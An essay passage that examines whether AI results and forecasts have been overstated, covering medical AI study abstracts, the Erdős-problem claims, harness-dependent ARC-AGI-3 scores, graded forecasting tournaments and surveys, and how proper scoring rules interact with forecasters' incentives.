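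An abstract can describe a weak study fairly if it mentions the weakness. Only nine abstracts said prospective trials were still needed, and none of the 23 that called the program superior said this. Seven papers said doctors could start using the program now, though researchers had tested only two of the seven programs prospectively in a real clinic.

Nagendran and colleagues found two completed randomised trials, which give some idea of what the missing tests might have shown. In earlier, non-randomised work, a program for diagnosing cataracts in children had an accuracy of 98% for diagnoses and 93% for treatment decisions. In the trial these fell to 87% and 71%, while senior consultants scored 99% and 97%. In the other trial, doctors who used a program that pointed out polyps during a colonoscopy found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 29% of patients, compared with 20% without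 it.

Commercial funding can explain only a small part of this record. Companies alone funded nine of the 81 studies, and academic sources alone funded 47. Academics also gain from striking results, but anyone who looked only for shareholdings would have missed most of the papers.

These programs predate the large language models behind today's chatbots. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of the newer systems from January 2022 to September 2025. A short summary of the review in Hawaii Medical Journal, *Large Language Model Evidence Gaps in Clinical Medicine*, reports that 22.7% of the studies used data from real patients and that 19, or about one in 240, were prospective randomised trials. These figures describe how the studies were designed and don't show how many abstracts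 overclaimed. Older weaknesses also persist in medical imaging. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a review of 13 studies published between 2017 and 2025, found that 12 relied on past cases.

Researchers can also make AI look worse than it is by testing weaker models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. It measured how far each paper's models were behind the best publicly available one at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The median gap was 10.45 points, somewhat more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much later Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that gave a test date and used a model with an index score, so the larger figure depends partly on estimated dates.

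Even so, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. In their invented example, a study tests GPT-4o mini, a small model, without web search or extended reasoning. The abstract says that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper turns this into "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". The result is accurate, but leaving out which model the researchers tested misleads readers towards scepticism about AI. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies with better models, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change.

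### Ten problems that were already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems. In early 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began listing them because he found it hard to keep track of which had been solved (Quanta Magazine, 2026). In October 2025 several people at OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5 had made progress on the list.

Three people described GPT-5's results on Erdős problems differently. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. The researcher Sébastien Bubeck said that it had "found solutions". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been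 open for decades.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his website, "open" meant that he personally didn't know of a paper that solved the problem, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Weil deleted his post, and The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted the mistake. Demis Hassabis, who runs rival Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

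Weil's statement was false, since other people had already solved the problems. Sellke's phrase was accurate but didn't explain what "listed" meant. Bubeck's was ambiguous, because finding a solution can mean either locating a published one or working out a new one. Weil made the worst error, but he may have misread "listed as open", as many people would. According to The Decoder, Bubeck knew what GPT-5 had contributed and chose the ambiguous wording anyway. If so, he had less excuse than Weil, though what he wrote was closer to the truth. All three could probably have avoided these problems by messaging Bloom before posting.

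Some of the criticism was also overstated. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". By Bloom's account, the model had found references he didn't know about, and people at OpenAI, not the model, presented them as something more. Finding those papers was useful in itself. The mathematician Terence Tao considers literature searches and other tedious work the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

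### Two scores for one model

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the opening of its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score on the ARC-AGI-3 test as 99.9%. The test consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives two scores, 99.9% and 62.7%.

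The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. Its best score with this harness was 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, using features OpenAI designed. Astra scored 99.9% with it, and still scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none".

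Both scores are genuine. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its maker's features. A customer who will use those features may reasonably care more about the higher score.

The comparison with OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise.

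The fault was a missing qualification, although anyone who looked could have found it. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reported both results in its headline on the day of the launch. Readers who took 99.9% as proof of AGI drew that inference themselves, and ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with labels. TNW's headline also goes too far, because a harness that stores a model's reasoning can't win a game unless the model has reasoned well.

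*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, reports that the highest score companies gave themselves on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, was 80.0%, while the highest in independent runs by the company Scale was roughly 59–61%. The two scores may come from different models, so the gap doesn't reliably measure how much companies inflate their results. The evidence of overstatement is stronger for Meta's Llama 4 models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. A buyer who saw those scores together would have assumed they all came from the same model.

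A broader study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), found no statistically significant evidence that models look more capable on the tests their developers advertise than on other tests. We would expect such a gap if companies trained their models to do well on the advertised tests or published only flattering scores. The comparison could easily miss some gaming, because it treated a test as one that developers had optimised for if any leading laboratory had ever reported a score on it, so one company's manipulation of one test might barely affect the average. But the result counts against the idea that published scores are mostly the product of gaming.

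### Who discovered the enzyme system?

On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

Both accounts could be true. "Helped" could mean anything from supplying the central idea to tidying up the last step, and a reader can't tell which without knowing what the group had already worked out. If the group's account is right, an announcement that left out those four years would omit an important qualification, even if every word in it was accurate. Either way, a reader who pictured Claude starting from nothing would be wrong.

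Both sides stand to gain credit for the discovery. Dated laboratory notes and a full record of what the Copenhagen researchers told Claude would be better evidence than either side's word, because they could show who had which idea first.

### Announcements that outsiders confirmed

Some announcements that sound like hype hold up when outsiders test them. When Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 because it could carry out cyber attacks, some critics thought the decision was marketing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own cyber evaluations in April and May, and the results supported the claim that the model was unusually capable.

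The institute doesn't sell the model, and its tests gave critics a more useful subject to debate than Anthropic's motives. They could ask, for example, whether a model that succeeded against targets prepared by testers would also succeed against a company whose staff were watching for intruders.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores are another example. In July 2026, before Astra's launch, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness had lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. ARC Prize's own runs in September showed that the same features made an enormous difference to Astra. They don't confirm the exact gain for Sol, but OpenAI was evidently right that the harness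 mattered, even though its argument could easily have passed for an excuse for a bad score.

### From results to forecasts

Someone who has overstated results before deserves closer checking. How much this should lower trust in their forecasts depends on why they overstated the results. A researcher who habitually leaves out failed tests may also forget them when judging how fast the field is moving, and so predict advances too early. Having misread a website once shows that a researcher should check his facts, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt his forecasts for the next ten years.

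An overstated result can also distort an honest forecaster's prediction. A forecaster who measures progress from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 99.9% sees a rise of 92 points, but the rise is 55 points when both models use the same harness. Anyone can put the smaller figure into the forecast and see how much the predicted date changes, without deciding whether the forecaster is trustworthy.

Forecasters should also be judged on their own records. Sellke wrote "listed as open" and Weil wrote "previously unsolved", and it would be unfair to mark down Sellke's predictions for Weil's mistake just because they had the same employer.

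A false claim that AI has done something is not evidence that AI won't do it later. In July 2026, nine months after the Erdős episode, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. Mathematicians had good reason to read that proof closely before believing it. But if it is correct, anyone who concluded from Weil's post that OpenAI's models were nowhere near solving open problems was wrong.

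## Have forecasts of AI progress been too high?

People who accuse AI researchers of hype often cite failed predictions, of which there are many. Forecasting tournaments and surveys provide a fairer test because their organisers wrote the questions in advance, so nobody could select only the embarrassing forecasts afterwards. Several have now run long enough for their forecasts to be graded.

### The 2022 tournament

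In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 specialists and superforecasters 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades their answers to the first 38 questions with known outcomes.

Four of these questions were about how well AI systems would do on hard tests. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions in many subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages. The fourth question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

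| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. But the four errors are not independent. The same improvements in language models probably raised all the scores, so anyone who underestimated those improvements would have been wrong on all four.

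The participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the specialists' was 0.60 million. The specialists were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate.

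Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both did much better than members of the public, but they didn't beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though there was no sign that even the median beat the trend formula. Extending past trends, which critics sometimes mock AI forecasters for doing, was therefore hard to improve on, at least over two or three years.

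The institute also found no correlation between participants' accuracy and how worried they were about human extinction. Someone who forecast 2024's test scores well has therefore not shown that their views about 2100 deserve more trust than anyone else's.

### Errors that cancel out

An earlier tournament covered more kinds of progress. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned questions about AI from Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts and gives more weight to members with good records. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) graded the forecasts on the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

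Taken together, Metaculus's forecasts of AI progress were neither too high nor too low, but they were too low for scores on AI tests and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. They were also slightly too high for economic indicators such as technology companies' market value, though chance could explain that.

Prieto saw problems with concluding that AI progress beats forecasts on tests and falls short of them everywhere else. One measure of computing power covered supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, so an overestimate of it is weak evidence about whether businesses find AI useful. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT appeared or very soon afterwards.

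The forecasts were not especially good, either. About 70% beat a forecast that treated every outcome in the range as equally likely, but the average score was well below that for similar questions on other subjects. The forecasters had no overall bias, but when they were too optimistic, they tended to be much too optimistic. For a calibrated forecaster, results land below the 10th percentile only a quarter as often as they land between the 10th and the 50th. In this tournament they landed below the 10th more often, which means the optimistic forecasts were far too confident.

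### What AI researchers told Katja Grace

In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies forecasts of AI, asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their median dates with events up to 2023. By his count, the researchers had expected six milestones too early and six too late. Their date for a machine writing a decent high school history essay, 2023, was exactly right.

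Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different researchers, and this time the forecasts were poor. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast, and none arrived late or on time. Some had been reached before the survey began. For example, a program had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the median researcher expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

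Alexander's tally makes the second group look somewhat worse than it was. The earliest median date for any milestone in the 2022 survey was 2024, so a review written in 2023 could not have found one that arrived later than forecast. A better sign of error is that eight of the nine arrived by a date the researchers had given less than a 10% chance. If their probabilities had been sound, we would expect at most about three of the 32 milestones to arrive that early. The researchers were too pessimistic even allowing for the review's date, although one product accounts for much of the surprise.

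People can disagree about whether a milestone has been reached. Alexander's table for 2016 counts two milestones as reached, transcribing accented speech and building a three-dimensional model from a video, but his table for 2022 counts both as unreached. If they don't count, four milestones arrived earlier than the first group forecast, instead of six.

Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a number of years that sounded sensible, such as a few for an easy task and fifty for a hard one, regardless of when they were asked. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. Someone who always says "about six years" will be right if asked in 2016 about something that happens in 2022, but wrong if asked again just before it happens.

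The answers also depended on the wording. In 2016 Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked when every occupation would be automated, the median answer was 2138. The two descriptions mean nearly the same thing, so the 77-year gap suggests that most respondents had no settled opinion. Neither date was a considered forecast, though a critic could call the first one hype and an enthusiast could call the second one timid.

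Some of the largest errors may be in mathematics. The 2016 group's median date for AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal was 2066, and the 2022 group's was 2037. If the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture that OpenAI announced in July 2026 is correct, the 2066 date was about forty years too late.

Experts have not always predicted AI progress better than general forecasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt asked skilled forecasters to predict AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Their predictions were too low, and experts' predictions were even lower. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, experts had predicted faster progress than the skilled forecasters.

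### Forecasts made since 2024

At the end of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel was still forecasting too little progress. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, and the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had solved three between them, so two more problems were enough to reach the score forecast for 2030.

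The next example draws on more problems. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In the spring of 2026, when the longest horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours, the median expert surveyed expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The superforecasters, who in 2022 had expected slower progress than the experts, now expected 8-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expected them by 2030.

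Forecasts for 2025 overestimated AI test scores but underestimated revenue. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the more worried people in the field, registered her forecasts in a survey in December 2024 and later graded them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated scores on almost every test. She had also expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (their December revenue multiplied by twelve) to reach about $17 billion, and it reached $30.5 billion, though part of the error may have come from starting with a 2024 figure that was too low. Other respondents made similar mistakes. They forecast a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the end of the year, but the best score was 81%, and revenue was about twice what they expected. The respondents were volunteers, who may be more enthusiastic about AI than a recruited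 panel, and this could explain why their test forecasts were too high.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had predicted much slower progress than occurred and experts somewhat slower, while company leaders had predicted faster progress than occurred, but "only a little". His rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised in six months happened in six to eighteen.

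At the top of that range, the leaders' forecasts were off by a factor of three, so calling the error "a little" is somewhat generous. A customer who buys software hoping for a feature in six months, and waits eighteen, has reason to complain. Todd also has an interest in the result, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. Still, he includes his own forecasts in the comparison and marks them as too slow.

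### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that people "should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added, according to The New Republic, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The sceptic Gary Marcus gives the remark the most prominent place in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, but omits Hinton's caveat that it might take ten years.

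The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction about reading scans from his advice about training. The advice was bad. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and that employers were advertising more than 7,000 vacancies in May 2026. The writer in The New Republic, a doctor in training, knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

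Hospitals could need more radiologists even if a program read scans better than all of them, so these figures don't show whether one does. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance schemes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. Caseloads also rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

The five-year version of the prediction still failed. According to a 2025 account quoted by Gans, most programs still checked for a single condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have had to switch between dozens of them to cover a day's work. The ten-year deadline fell in 2026. Testing that version would require prospective trials across the whole range of scans, and few have been done.

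Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis. According to The Decoder, he also admitted overestimating how fast the field would move. His words allow the narrower interpretation, but his advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if reading images was nearly the whole job, and he was no expert on the rest of it. He hedged about the date but was certain of the outcome. Early successes with images gave him reason to expect rapid progress, but not to call the end of a profession obvious. Gans, who found the argument compelling at the time, recalls that neither of the two prominent AI researchers on stage objected.

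### "90 percent of the code"

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he expected AI to be writing 90% of the code soon: "I think we’ll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, left out the "I think" and wrote that AI "will be writing" 90%. The "may" in his second prediction was missing from a photo caption.

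Amodei never said whose code he meant. If he meant the whole software industry, he was wrong, as ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* concluded after the six months had passed. When The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about the prediction, it answered "Grade: F".

About seven months after the prediction, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant that AI wrote 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company's average nearer 50%, counting lines that engineers had merged into its shared code. That estimate rests partly on private conversations with employees,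 so outsiders can't easily check it.

A year after the prediction, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) suggested that AI might be writing 90% or more of all new lines of code. It gave no data, but explained how the figure could be true and still mislead. If programmers still write 100 lines a day by hand, and people use AI to produce another 900 for small programs that nobody would have written before, then AI writes 90% of the code while programmers have as much work as ever.

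The prediction was false at six months even for Amodei's own company, but it was not far off, since Redwood's post forecast that a reasonable version of it would come true after nine to fifteen months. The post's author objected less to the prediction's boldness than to the later claim that it had come true, and noted that Amodei had an incentive to make AI progress look fast and his own record look good. The author doesn't think AI is a fad, and puts the chance of it taking over the world within ten years at about 20%. The author also praises Amodei for making a prediction that people could check, and worries that criticism will teach company heads to be vaguer.

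### How fast is *AI 2027* coming true?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described in detail how AI companies might automate their own programming and reach superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since stressed that 2027 was their most likely single year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Someone who gave 2027 a 20% chance and spread most of the rest thinly over the following thirty years would think 2027 more likely than any other year, but would have a later median date.

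Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions with events. They estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they revised this to about 75%. A development that the scenario placed a year after its publication would take about eighteen months at the first pace and sixteen at the second.

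Accuracy varied widely among the predictions behind the overall figure. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation hit $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Progress in time horizons on coding tasks matched the pace in the forecasters' model, but was two-thirds of the pace in a graph they had mistakenly drawn from it.

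The score also depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to stop these from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a more flattering 75% from the start. They may also have scored one prediction too harshly. The AI Futures Project, their organisation, explains that they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. By the end of the year the speed-up had grown to about the level they thought it had started from, so the real progress added almost nothing to their score.

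They rated their qualitative predictions more favorably, judging most of them to be on pace. They admit that some were easy. For example, their account of how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when they published it. They marked down their guess that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, because the actual lead appeared to be two months at most.

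*AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 scored well, but its forecast of superintelligence could still be wrong, because it depends on AI speeding up its own development far more than it had by then. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts of this kind rely too much on tidy test problems. He cites figures from OpenAI and Google in which AI handles much shorter tasks in the companies' real work than on such problems. He says the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* implied. By that measure, progress was well below 75% of the scenario's pace.

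The forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved them earlier again in April 2026. Kokotajlo's median for when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones went from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. By November, Mother Jones had quoted him as saying that the intelligence explosion would happen "in 2027 after all". Someone who only wanted attention would have had little reason to announce the later dates. But a forecaster who has given several dates can also point to whichever turns out best, so it is fairest to judge him by the first.

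### The sceptics' record

Sceptics have made dated predictions too. In 2025, Marcus predicted that by the end of the year no single system would solve more than four of a set of tasks he had agreed on with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. *2025 in AI predictions*, an online review, marks this as correct. Gans and his co-authors also predicted well in their book *Prediction Machines*, which discussed Hinton's remark and listed five jobs in medical imaging that people would go on doing, such as interpreting a program's output and overruling it.

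In 2023 Jessica Taylor, who wrote "The AI Timelines Scam", set a puzzle that asked for a sequence of twenty words with certain words repeated two or three times in a row. She thought a language model might solve that exact puzzle by 2025 but would probably fail at a similar task that people find easy. She later marked this prediction false and said she had underestimated progress, especially from models trained to reason step by step. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold, and the researchers who thought ChatGPT's abilities were years away, also underestimated progress, on a larger scale.

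Other sceptical statements are hard to grade. In his Hall of Fame essay, Marcus wrote that AI still couldn't "reliably" solve river-crossing puzzles, in which a traveller has to ferry several things over in the right order. He didn't say what success rate would count as reliable, so people could disagree about whether a model that solves 95 out of 100 puzzles qualifies. He also doubted that AI would do Nobel-quality science on its own in "the next few years", and it is too early to judge that. Andrew Ng's view that AGI is "decades away or longer" can't be confirmed for a very long time, although it could be proved wrong as early as next year.

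Marcus is also loose with other people's hedges. He writes that Amodei "promised" AI smarter than a Nobel laureate "as early as 2026". But "as early as" gives the earliest date on which something might happen, and a person who says it has promised nothing. (Jack Clark, Amodei's co-founder, was blunter, and Marcus quotes him saying that such systems "will be built" in late 2026 or early 2027.)

### Test scores, revenue and jobs

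The errors seem to differ by subject. Forecasters in 2022 badly underestimated test scores. Those in 2025 predicted some scores too high and others too low, and they underestimated the companies' revenue. The boldest predictions about jobs have been much too high so far. Besides Hinton's, *2025 in AI predictions* lists one from an online commentator who thought that Manus, an AI agent, would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement.

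Such a gap is likely because a test score rises as soon as somebody trains a better model, whereas a hospital that wants to replace a radiologist needs the regulator, the insurer and the public health schemes to agree. Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, adds that a complex job consists of many tasks, so when a machine takes over one or two, people spend more time on the others. He expects this to last until AI can do all of the tasks.

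The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the forecasts of test scores come from tournaments and panels, while those of jobs come from people who said something striking in public. The median specialist in 2022 may have forecast employment well. The tournament did ask about the share of adults in the labour force in rich countries, but the answer won't be known until 2030.

Higher revenue than expected shows that forecasters underestimated demand for AI, but it doesn't show how much customers gained from it. Companies can spend heavily on AI in the hope of savings that never come.

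Forecasts on every subject are harder to check when they are worded vaguely. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions* calls this mostly false but says that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Enthusiasts and sceptics will both feel that 2025 proved them right, because enthusiasts can point to the Olympiad medal and sceptics can point to any chore that a child can do and a model can't.

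Betting on a forecast forces people to state it more clearly. Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, has bet a mathematician, at odds of three to one, that within five years AI will be able to write number theory papers good enough for a leading journal, at a cost of $100,000 or less per paper. They may still disagree about which papers are good enough, but nobody will be able to claim afterwards that the bet was about something else.

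### Which forecasts people remember

Marcus's Hall of Fame also includes Musk's 2019 statement that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure". It belongs there because Musk ran the company, gave a date and a number, and was very wrong. But anyone can compile a list of famous failures, however good most forecasts are. If 1,000 people each make a prediction and 50 of the predictions are absurdly optimistic, a list can include those 50 and omit the other 950.

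Even someone who collects forecasts without looking for failures gets a biased sample. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the forecasts it graded had overestimated AI, and explained that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect something impressive.

A complete record of a forecaster's predictions avoids this problem. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the coming year and grades those from the previous year. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The grades are the report's own, and a hit rate of 48% means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Still, someone who saw only the 23 misses would not know that the report graded the other 46 as at least partly correct.

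Grading forecasts early creates a bias in the other direction. Suppose one forecaster predicts that AI will do something by 2030 and another predicts that it won't. The optimist could be proved right in 2026, but the pessimist can't be proved right until 2030 is over, so any verdict reached before then favours the optimist.

The Olympiad question in the 2022 tournament asked for a year, so it had an answer by 2025 only because AI succeeded. Leaving it out raises the average probability given to the remaining results to 30% for the specialists and 12% for the superforecasters. Both groups still look too pessimistic about test scores. Forecasts of AGI or mass unemployment by 2030 can also be settled early only if they come true, so they can't yet be shown to be wrong.

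## Can hype be recognised when a forecast is made?

A student choosing a career now has to decide which forecasters to believe without waiting until 2030 to see who was right. There is a good case that she can't tell an exaggerated forecast from an honest one that early. The case begins with the best-known method for getting forecasters to say what they really think.

In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to grade forecasts. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit him as the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". The Brier score is a penalty, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says there is a 90% chance of rain gets a penalty of 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry.

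Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance that AI will do most office work within five years. If she says 30%, the Brier score gives her a 30% chance of a 0.49 penalty and a 70% chance of a 0.09 penalty, for an expected penalty of 0.21. If she says 90%, her expected penalty is 0.57. Her expected penalty is lowest when she says 30%. The Brier score is therefore called a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a paper on testing AI programs as forecasters, shows that a forecaster who believes *q* and says *p* expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². She can't avoid the first term, and the second is the penalty added by misreporting her belief.

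*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that exaggerating a probability by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier penalty. Forecasting 90% when the true probability is 30% adds 0.36.

### When optimism pays

People who make public forecasts about AI usually have more to gain than a good score. Suppose a forecaster believes an outcome has probability *q* but can state any probability *p*, and that she also receives a reward for optimism equal to *k* times *p*. She maximises *kp* − (*p* − *q*)² by stating *q* + *k*/2. If she believes 30% and *k* is 0.4, she will say 50%. An honest person who believes 50% will say the same, and so will someone who believes 70% but gains equally from sounding cautious.

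| Forecaster | Belief | Reward for optimism (*k*) | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter | 30% | 0.4 | 50% |
| Honest forecaster | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Forecaster rewarded for caution | 70% | −0.4 | 50% |

The student hears "50%" from all three. One number can't tell her both what a forecaster believes and what the forecaster gains.

A listener who knew the forecaster's reward could subtract its effect. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so he has a reason to overstate the chance of rain. The mayor can pay him in a way that cancels this interest, but only if she knows how much he gains from each decision. If she knows only roughly, she can't guarantee an honest forecast, but she can limit how far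 it departs from what he believes. In the office-work illustration, a listener who knows that *k* lies between 0.2 and 0.6 can infer that a forecaster who says 50% believes something between 20% and 40%, but nobody has such figures for the head of an AI company.

Scoring also becomes less reliable when people act on the forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows that proper scoring rules can stop rewarding honesty when a forecast changes the chance of the event, as when a promise attracts the money needed to fulfil it. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) gives the example of a company that asks whether a new electric vehicle will sell before deciding whether to build it. If pessimistic answers lead the company to cancel the vehicle, nobody can find out whether those answers were right.

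All this assumes that the promoter knows what she really believes and deliberately misstates it. If owning shares has gradually led her to believe that the chance really is 50%, even a perfect lie detector would not flag her forecast.

### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator?

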